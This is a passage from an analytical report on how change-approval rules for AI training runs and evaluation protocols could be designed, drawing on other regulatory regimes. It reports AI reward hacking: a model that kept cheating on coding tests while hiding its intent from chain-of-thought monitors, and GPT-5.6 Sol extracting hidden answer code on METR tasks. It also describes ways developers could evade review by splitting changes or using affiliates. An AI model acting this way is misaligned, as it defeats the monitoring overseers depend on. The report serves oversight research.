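In most of the other systems, the people who want a change also decide whether it is significant. The dissent report addresses this problem by giving someone the job of arguing against them. The guidelines also make a senior leader directly responsible for the safety case and count safety in performance reviews. But everyone involved still works for OpenAI, and a dissenter can challenge only the changes that the training team brings forward.

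The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover RL training but not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI filled part of this gap in November, when it divided a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review happens however many small changes came before it, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a large change into smaller ones. But a model can still change a great deal within one stage.

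### Which changes reopen a review

The published accounts are clearer about when a review has to happen than about which changes to an approved run would require another. For the kinds of request described at the start, the rules would probably work like this:

| Event during an approved RL run | Likely treatment at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The team wants two more weeks of training | Unclear |
| The team replaces a faulty grader | No specific rule published; new review if the fault might invalidate the safety case |
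| The team wants live internet access | Not allowed in frontier training |
| Somebody finds a new security flaw | Pause of every affected run if the flaw might invalidate the safety case |
| Staff want to use the model for their own work | Safety review before internal deployment |

The first entry is unclear because OpenAI wants documentation before "continuing" a run, which could mean restarting it after a pause or extending it past its planned end. If extensions count, each one would need its own documentation, and a team would gain nothing by splitting a run. If only restarts count, a team might be able to extend a run several times under the original safety case.

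Under the guidelines, further RL on the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra needs a safety case, whether it continues the old run or starts a new one. When OpenAI decided to cancel the model, it used the model's predecessor as the baseline for honesty and respect for permissions, according to the report quoted by thezvi. Some of the model's abilities may have improved, but OpenAI didn't let that make up for the decline.

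### Whether smaller runs add up

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. Raj mentions no minimum job size. Without one, a team can't escape the requirement by splitting its work into smaller jobs.

One safety case might cover hundreds of jobs, and OpenAI hasn't published a limit on how much training a single case can cover. The Insider reports that each job gets its own identifier, so the company probably has the records it would need to keep a running total of training across jobs, but none of the public accounts mentions such a total.

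A useful total must distinguish between runs that build on each other and runs that don't. Suppose the run that OpenAI held back in August had been ten times as large as a typical small run. If researchers start ten small runs from the same version of the model, they get ten models, each with a tenth of the extra training. If each run starts where the last one stopped, they get one model with all of it. Both plans use the same compute, but only the second recreates the large run. Keeping a total for each chain of successive runs, rather than for the whole company, would show the difference.

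Even separate runs can have a cumulative effect, because researchers learn from them. A team might try ten graders in ten small runs, then use the best one in its next approved run. That run could produce a more capable model than the reviewers expected while staying within the approved compute.

Outside scrutiny is also concentrated on large runs. Under agreements announced in November, METR will assess alignment and monitoring at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that both assessments will focus on the company's largest RL run. Starting there makes sense when staff are limited. But if OpenAI later split the same training into several medium-sized runs, the assessments would focus on less of it, unless METR could also see how the runs were connected.

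### A fault in a small share of training

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had accidentally scored models' written reasoning in a small share of training, a fault that shows the limits of size as a measure. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and OpenAI's monitoring systems check it for signs of unauthorised behaviour. If a grader scores this text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, whether or not it reflects what the model does next.

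Researchers at OpenAI had demonstrated this in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but often stopped mentioning it. The Indian Express reports that, for this reason, OpenAI's September guidelines call for hiding the chain of thought from automated graders.

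Suppose an RL run consists of a million attempts, and a mistake in the settings lets the grader see the reasoning in 10,000 of them. That is 1% of the run, far below a 10% threshold. The mistake adds no compute, because the model would have made those attempts anyway. A cumulative rule would not count it either, because nobody proposed it as a change.

The size of such a fault matters to some extent, because a model probably learns less from 10,000 graded attempts than from a million, and 1% may be too little to affect its behaviour at all. To find out, the developer would have to test whether its monitors still catch as much misbehaviour as they would in a model trained without the fault. A compute threshold would never trigger that test. An automatic check of what each grader can see would be more reliable, because it could catch the mistake before the run started.

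### Perplexity as a shared threshold

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt thresholds for increasingly capable models. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards the thresholds with perplexity alongside other evaluations.

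Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gives the actual next token a probability $p_i$ each time, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Unlike FLOP, perplexity reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute. As with any fixed capability level, developers can't avoid a perplexity threshold by splitting training into smaller parts.

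OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 13.5, even though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring perplexity per character would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text and no model had seen it in training. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code.

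Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap for approving RL runs, because RL rewards a model for completing tasks rather than for predicting text. The run that OpenAI held back in August could therefore have made the model much more capable without improving its perplexity. Any threshold for such runs would have to rely mainly on the other evaluations, and a developer can change those scores by changing how it runs the tests.

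## AI evaluations: how far small protocol changes move results

A rule based on test scores works only if the scores mean the same thing for every model. In 2026 METR, ARC Prize and Epoch AI, which run three of the best-known tests of AI ability, each published cases in which the same models got different results because the test or its scoring had changed.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that an AI model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In its current version, METR gives the model 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets it try each one several times. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's estimated chance of success is

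$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

Until March 2026, METR's software also penalised steep curves. METR (2026) calls this a modelling mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow. The suite has few tasks long enough that a strong model fails them, so little data constrains the far end of that model's curve, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR published the estimates from before and after the fix.

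The same post shows how much other reasonable choices affect results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve steeper.

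The treatment of cheating made a much bigger difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data:

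| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three and doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. This was probably right, because a rule tied to the time horizon could have led to opposite conclusions from the same model behaviour.

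### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and it scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, originally tested every model through the same minimal harness. According to The Decoder, the aim was to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the software around it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

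In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the minimal harness handicapped its models. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises long histories instead of cutting them off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

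When GPT-6 Astra came out five weeks later, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's features. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

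TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol used the standard harness and Astra used a different one. Of that 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from the change of harness for Astra.

### The FrontierMath correction

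FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI, which has access to some of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

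According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models rank in a similar order on the new version but all score higher, presumably because the first version marked some correct answers wrong. Epoch has kept the first version and its results online.

Similar rankings are good enough for somebody choosing between models, but they are less useful to a regulator whose rule applies at a fixed score, because the correction could move every model across that score at once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with new harnesses. The order of models could still be predicted quite well when their scores no longer could.

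### Why effort is a poor threshold

An approval rule could exempt protocol changes that cost little or alter few lines of code. The changes so far show how badly that would work:

| Change | Work involved | Effect on results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR removes the penalty on steep curves | One term in a formula | Recent horizons fall by up to 20% |
| METR counts cheating as success | New labels for existing attempts | 11.3 hours becomes more than 270 |
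| OpenAI changes the ARC-AGI-3 harness | Two settings | 13.3% becomes 38.3% |
| METR replaces its testing software | A move to a different system | Three models' horizons move by 1 to 3 minutes |
| Epoch corrects FrontierMath | 147 problems corrected or removed | Scores rise, rankings stay similar |

A threshold based on effort would require review for the new software but not for the two settings. The number of tokens a test uses is no better a guide to how much a change affects results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 coding tasks with three harnesses. One model used twice as many tokens per solved task with one harness as with another, yet the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success.

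The threshold should instead depend on how much a change is likely to move the result, as the nuclear rule's criterion on methods of evaluation does. Evaluators can't reliably predict this from the type of change, so they have to measure it. Harnesses hardly mattered in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, but on a related coding test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and found 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the effect also depends on the benchmark in safety tests.

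### A bridge test

In a bridge test, the evaluator runs the old and new protocols on the same models and publishes both sets of results with their uncertainty. The protocol change needs approval if it would alter a decision that depends on the evaluation, or if the shift in results could exceed a limit set beforehand.

METR did most of this in January 2026, when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its testing software. METR (2026) gives old and new horizons for the retested models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one early GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. Two did significantly better with the old software, but METR attributes most of the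 overall shift to the new tasks and to chance. Because the shift went in opposite directions for GPT-4 and GPT-5, a bridge test needs several models, including some close to the score at which a decision changes.

For a test that models pass or fail task by task, the calculation is short. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *b* the number that a model solves only under the new protocol, and *c* the number it solves only under the old one. The shift and its standard error are

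$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of *d*. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model solves 50% of the tasks, and the evaluator has set a limit of 3 points on unapproved shifts. The same shift looks very different on a large test and a small one:

| Tasks | Old score | New score | Solved only under new / only under old | Shift, with 95% confidence interval |
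| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 46% | 52% | 44 / 20 | +6 points (+2.1 to +9.9) |
| 50 | 46% | 52% | 6 / 3 | +6 points (−5.6 to +17.6) |

With 400 tasks, the change clearly needs approval because it moves the model's score past 50% and the best estimate of the shift is twice the limit. With 50 tasks, the interval includes zero, so an evaluator could report "no significant difference" even though the true shift might be 15 points. If the protocol change alters the outcome on 16% of tasks, as in the larger test, an evaluator needs about 340 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point shift.

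The evaluator should therefore treat a change as small only if the whole interval lies within the limit. At the same 16%, the evaluator would need about 680 tasks to rule out a shift of more than 3 points, even if the measured shift were zero. An evaluator with fewer tasks can repeat each one several times to reduce random variation, or argue for a wider limit. Otherwise a reviewer has to decide without a clear measurement.

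Many real tests are too small to show whether a change stays within a 3-point limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems, one in OpenAI's web app and one with Epoch's harness. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same in both runs. The measured shift is zero, give or take roughly 8 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used 15 customer-service tasks and found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks. A single run could vary by 13 points by chance, so the paper presents the shift as an estimate and doesn't claim to have tested it.

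Evaluators could also split a protocol change into revisions that each fall below the approval threshold, so the bridge test should compare each revision with the last approved protocol, not with the most recent version. Evaluators therefore need to keep the approved protocol working and test models while they are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

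### Choices that all favour one result

An evaluator can also choose among several defensible protocols after seeing the scores. Suppose a test involves five choices, such as the token limit and how to treat crashed runs, and each moves the score up or down by one point. An evaluator who makes these choices without regard to the score will usually end up near the middle, with a 1 in 32 chance that all five favour the model. One who picks the higher score every time gains 5 points. As with outcome switching in clinical trials, each choice can look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer needs to know which results the evaluator had seen before making it.

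OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows how hard it is to judge such changes from outside. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Other edits helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. Deliberate selection is less likely because the edits went in both directions, but enough of them favoured OpenAI to warrant an explanation for each one.

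The post also said each score was the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at the highest effort. The published 99.9% matches ARC Prize's result at a lower effort. The difference is trivial here, but taking the highest score can matter when results are noisy. If six settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2 points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

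*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

It's less clear how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores with ten on which they hadn't. If developers were tuning models to the benchmarks they report, or publishing only flattering scores, models should look more capable on the first group. The study found no statistically significant evidence of this. That counts against large and widespread inflation, but a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss inflation of a few points on a few tests.

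A developer wants high scores in a launch post but may prefer low ones on tests of dangerous abilities, where high scores lead to more safeguards. An evaluator who used a minimal harness for such a test could seriously underestimate what the model can do with better software. For safety decisions, the protocol should therefore use a harness at least as strong as the one the developer uses in its advertising.

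METR limits selective choice by picking the harness on a small development set of tasks and then running the model on a separate, larger set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It also publishes alternative analyses, so readers can see that its standard method tends to give higher figures. Most of the other analysis methods it tried in March would lower recent 50% horizons.

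### The case against freezing a protocol

Freezing a protocol prevents selective changes but also preserves its errors. If Epoch AI had frozen FrontierMath, it would still be using problems it knew were faulty. Protocols also become outdated as models improve. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025 because they kept running out. Under the old limit, the test would have increasingly measured how briefly a model could reason. In a test of dangerous abilities, such a limit could make a model look safer than it is.

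These are good reasons to let evaluators correct errors immediately, without waiting for approval, as trial investigators may do when patients face an immediate hazard. The evaluator can publish the corrected score alongside the old one, and the approvers can then decide which score counts for decisions. A bridge test takes time, though. METR says one full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and testing several models under two protocols would take longer. A bridge test also reveals little when every new model scores close to 100% on the old test.

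Corrections can also be applied selectively. In January 2026 Epoch found a mistake in the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. This saved money and affected at most one problem in 48, but weaker models could not gain the point. The later review covered the whole benchmark, which is fairer because it doesn't depend on which scores looked surprising.

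### What evaluators publish about changes

Evaluators now document their changes fairly well, but few describe anyone outside who has to approve them:

| Publisher | Record of changes | Old results | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Dated list, with public code and data | Both versions of the suite online | None described |
| Epoch AI | Numbered versions, with dated explanations | First version online | None described |
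| ARC Prize | Dated changelog and labelled harnesses | Both harnesses reported for Astra | Academic panel reviews the methods and policy |
| OpenAI's Astra launch post | Footnotes on test conditions | Forlini relied on archived copies | None described |

A log doesn't always show how much a change affected results. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) recorded new versions of 15 games and a new human baseline. The benchmark used to compare models with the second-best person on each level, and now compares them with the median person. A given performance scores at least as high under the new baseline, but the entry doesn't include any model's score under both rules.

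ARC Prize's panel reviews its general approach rather than individual results, and exceptions can occur. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve published Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Neither the policy nor the results page explains why. Stopping the run that scored 62.7% at $10,000 would probably have lowered its score, so a spending cap is part of the protocol.

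Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers should state what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. Doing so would take little effort and would have answered most of the questions about the Astra post.

Some evaluators need a developer's permission to publish. OpenAI required that it review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

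## The cases compared, and a change rule worked through

The eight sets of rules differ most in what they measure and in whether they add changes up:

| Case | Baseline | Measure of a change | Per-change or cumulative | Time window | Who classifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plants | Safety report, including changes since its last update | Effect on accident risk, dose and methods | Per-change | None, but a report every two years | The operator |
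| Air permits | Emissions before the project | Tons a year | Per project, with related changes combined | Three-year presumption; five years for the net total | The company |
| EU public contracts | Original price | Share of the price | Cumulative for small changes, per-change for necessary or unforeseen ones | Life of the contract | The public body |
| Medical devices (510(k)) | Version FDA last cleared | Likely effect on safety or effectiveness | Cumulative | Until the next clearance | The maker |
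| Clinical trials | Protocol as last amended | Likely effect on safety, rights or data | Per-change | None | The sponsor; in the US, an ethics board too |
| EU AI law | Start of pre-training, or the original model for other companies | FLOP | Cumulative for the original developer, apparently per-change for others | Life of the model | The company doing the training |
| AI developers' rules | Often the last assessment or risk report | Capability or risk | Often cumulative | Six months in several policies | The developer's staff |
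| AI evaluations | None fixed | None agreed | No general rule | None | The evaluator |

In almost every case, the organisation that wants the change also makes the first decision about its size. American ethics boards are the main exception, since they see even minor amendments to a trial. In the other systems, an outsider may check later, as when the EPA disputes how a company grouped its projects.

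Under the European rules for contracts and compute, anyone with the records can check the total, but euros and FLOP are poor guides to harm. The device rule is based directly on harm, but engineers add up changes by judgement, so two honest engineers could reach different totals. Radiation doses measure harm fairly directly and are easy to add up, yet nuclear regulators chose to judge each change against the latest dose. The lack of a common unit therefore can't be the only reason that cumulative rules are rare.

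### Avoiding a threshold and causing harm

| Case | Evidence of splitting or avoidance | Evidence of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plants | No documented case of splitting | Tube leak at San Onofre, after one large change |
| Air permits | 3M's twelve permits; Texas estimates just below thresholds | No measurement of extra pollution from splitting |
| Public contracts | Strong bunching, mostly from smaller purchases where researchers could tell | Signs of favouritism in the Czech Republic, higher prices in Hungary, better results in the US |
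| Medical devices | Long series of approved changes, with no sign of evasion | A failed hip implant and heart wire, with no comparison against full approval |
| Clinical trials | Frequent undisclosed changes to outcomes | Switching often favoured significant results |
| EU AI law | None yet | None yet |
| AI developers' rules | None published | Flattery in GPT-4o, after several changes in one update |
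| AI evaluations | Unexplained score edits, in both directions | Misleading comparisons between models |

The evidence that people respond to thresholds is very strong. The clearest case is the spike in American contracts, which moved when the government raised the threshold.

The evidence that splitting causes damage is much weaker. None of the studies compares similar changes made whole and in parts, which would be needed to measure the damage. The Hungarian study measures what happens when officials have more discretion, whether or not they split anything. A cumulative rule would not have stopped the new generators at San Onofre, which were a single change, or the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI tested as a whole. The hip implant comes closest to an example of damage from splitting, because a long series of small differences separated it from the first devices in its chain. But FDA cleared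 each step, so nobody had to evade review.

This doesn't show that splitting is harmless. When someone successfully splits a large change to stay under an approval threshold, the records look like ordinary small changes. Serious accidents are also rare, so even if researchers found 100 split changes and none had caused an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3%.

### How AI training differs

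A nuclear operator can calculate a dose in rem, but AI developers have no settled unit of risk. OpenAI's proposal for shared industry thresholds leaves the level of even the first threshold undecided, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Without a settled unit, a developer can keep an accurate total of a quantity that has little bearing on risk.

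Training also changes much faster than the older systems were designed to handle. A typical heart device had roughly three supplements a year, and a trial amendment took more than eight months on average to get its last approval. A training run could finish before its first few changes had gone through either process.

The Czech study of bunching used more than 45,000 purchases, but there are few AI developers. If the twelve companies with published safety policies each extended ten training runs a year, they would produce 120 cases annually, too few to show a reliable spike below a threshold. A regulator could, however, read the file on every case, which no procurement office could do for all its purchases.

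Some of the most important changes to a run, such as giving the model a web browser, cost nothing. The closest precedent is a clinical trial sponsor who switches the primary outcome after collecting the data, though the sponsor can still analyse the original outcome. A developer can take the browser away, but it can't undo what the model did with it, and the skills the model learned may remain in its weights.

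### One training run under three rules

Suppose a reviewer approves a run of 10^26 FLOP, and changes above 10% need a new approval. The team extends the run four times, by 8%, 7%, 9% and 6% of the amount first approved. It also replaces a grader after the first extension and gives the model a web browser after the third. Neither change uses extra compute.

We assume the reviewer approves every request. After examining a request for more compute, the reviewer treats the enlarged run as the new baseline. The last column adds a list of changes, including new graders and new tools, that need approval at any size.

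| Change | Total compute (FLOP) | Per-change rule | Cumulative rule | Cumulative rule with a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension of 8% | 1.08×10^26 | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| New grader | 1.08×10^26 | No approval | No approval | **Approval** |
| Extension of 7% | 1.15×10^26 | No approval | **Approval** (15% in total) | **Approval** |
| Extension of 9% | 1.24×10^26 | No approval | No approval (7.8% of the new baseline) | No approval |
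| Web browser | 1.24×10^26 | No approval | No approval | **Approval** |
| Extension of 6% | 1.30×10^26 | No approval | **Approval** (13% of the new baseline) | **Approval** |
| Number of reviews | | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Under the per-change rule, the run grows by 30% and gains a browser without anyone outside the team looking at it.

The cumulative rule requires two reviews whatever the order of the extensions. Even the two smallest add up to 13%, so the second extension always crosses the threshold, and the last two always cross it again. Splitting the 30% into thirty extensions of 1% also requires two reviews, at the eleventh and the twenty-third. A team that discloses its full plan and requests the whole 30% at once needs only one review.

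The cumulative rule still partly covers the free changes. When the reviewer examines the second extension, the new grader should appear among the differences from the approved run, and the browser should appear at the fourth. But the model has already used the browser by then, and if the team had stopped after the third extension, no reviewer would have seen that change at all. With the list, the review happens before the model gets the browser.

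Adding the list doesn't have to double the number of reviews. In the table, a review of a listed change covers only that change. If the reviewer instead examines the whole run each time and resets the baseline, the grader review approves the run at 1.08×10^26 FLOP. The 7% extension is 6.5% of that baseline and needs no approval, but the 9% extension brings the total increase to 14.8% and needs approval. The browser review comes next, and the last extension is only 4.8% of the latest baseline, so it needs no approval. This makes three reviews instead of four, though each takes longer.

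A list that covers graders should make an exception for urgent repairs. The team could switch off a faulty grader, or pause the run, at any time. Only the replacement would need approval, since a new grader can have faults of its own.

### Moving one extension to an affiliate

Now suppose the developer sends the weights to an affiliate after the second extension, and the affiliate carries out the 9% extension and sends them back. If each company keeps its own total, the affiliate's is 9%, which is below the threshold. The developer's last extension is 5.2% of its baseline, so it needs no approval either. The model has still received 1.30×10^26 FLOP, but the extension rule has led to one review instead of two.

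This would be detectable if the developer logged a cryptographic hash of the weights at the start and end of each training stage. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. The log would show that the last extension started from a different version of the model than the one the second extension ended with. The reviewer could then ask who had trained the model in between, and how much compute they had used.

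OpenAI's guidelines already call for something similar, for a different reason. 杨亮 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that under the guidelines, training processes should make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that the company can remove the effects of its outputs. A developer that can do this can probably also identify the earlier models used in training a given model.

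The hashes do not reveal the affiliate's training in two cases. If the affiliate keeps the trained model and releases it under its own name, the developer's log has no gap, so the reviewer would need a record of every transfer of weights out of the company. The affiliate could also train its copy, use it to write training examples, and send back only the examples. The developer's weights would then have an unbroken history, and only a record of where the training data came from would reveal the affiliate's contribution.

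### Three edits to an evaluation protocol

The same scheme works for a test, with the shift in scores in place of compute. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model solves at least 50% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability. Under the approved protocol, the model solves 53%. An edit needs approval if it could move scores by more than 3 points. The test is large enough to measure such shifts precisely.

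| Edit | Score afterwards | Per-change rule | Cumulative rule | Cumulative rule with a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower token limit, to save money | 51% | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Crashed attempts count as failures | 49.5% | No approval | **Approval** (3.5 points in total) | **Approval** |
| Some tasks removed as unfair, after the evaluator has seen the model's answers | 48.5% | No approval | No approval (1 point from the new baseline) | **Approval** |

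Under the per-change rule, three small edits remove the need for safeguards without any change to the model. The list covers the last edit, the removal of faulty tasks, because of its timing. Removing faulty tasks is good practice, but an evaluator who already knows which tasks the model solved can choose ones whose removal lowers its score.

Shifts in scores can't be added as reliably as FLOP. If the attempts that crash are mostly long ones that already fail under the lower token limit, the first two edits together will move the score by less than 3.5 points. The evaluator therefore has to compare the current protocol with the last approved one in a bridge test instead of adding separate estimates.

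The effects of edits can also cancel out. A better harness might raise one model's score by 4 points while a lower token limit reduces it by 4. The token limit might hardly matter for a model that writes less, so the same two edits would raise its score by almost 4 points. This problem doesn't arise with compute in a training run, which only goes up. A reviewer who sees a net shift of zero should still ask which edits produced it and whether the evaluator checked other models.

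### What review costs

The main evidence that heavier approval can slow work without reducing failures comes from software. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA, a research programme at Google, asked almost 1,000 people who build and run software how often their teams released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the team recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. It then sorted the answers into four groups, from low to "elite" performers.

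Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body such as a change advisory board. DORA found no link between formal approval and fewer failed changes. Its data supported the explanation that extra approvals worsen results by leading teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. A clear process helped, since people who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group.

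The batching result matters for training runs. Teams have a reason to split changes to stay under a per-change threshold, but also to combine them so that they go through the fixed overhead of a review only once. A team might hold back a new grader until it also wants a browser and two more weeks of training, then submit all three together. The reviewer would see how the changes interact, but if the model later misbehaved, it would be harder to tell which change caused it.

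DORA's study can't show that approval boards cause poor performance, because it surveyed people only once and so can't establish which came first. DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so teams with unreliable software may have more boards because they had more failures. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably favoured teams that already liked its methods.

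The comparison of performance groups is also partly circular, because approval takes time and slow delivery is part of what makes a team a low performer. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, explains that the failure rate never fitted well with DORA's other measures, so DORA added a measure of unplanned repair work in 2024.

The separate test of failure rates is more relevant to safety, but the survey measured failures crudely. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest being 0–15%, so a board could have cut failures from 12% to 4% without changing the answer. One sentence in the report describes earlier research as linking heavier approval to lower failure rates, but this is probably a slip, because that research found no such benefit according to the next paragraph. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* also quotes a 2018 book by DORA's researchers, which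 found no correlation between approval and failure rates.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has better data on failures. Its *Implementing technology change* analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their computer systems in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms classified as major. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year.

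A high approval rate could mean that a board asks too few questions, or that teams don't bring it bad proposals. The higher failure rate for major changes doesn't show which explanation is right, since those changes are harder. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer problems, which counts against removing controls altogether.

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better too. Software engineers often split changes because a small change is easier to test and reverse. But the failure rates don't show that splitting a particular change makes it safer. If a firm replaced one major change with three changes of average risk, the chance of at least one incident would be 4.7%, compared with 3.8% for the major change. Splitting would help only if the smaller changes were less risky than average or their incidents were easier to fix.

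Newer publications add little direct evidence about approval. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. It recommends review by colleagues, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes, and warns that treating all changes equally leaves reviewers without time for the ones that matter.

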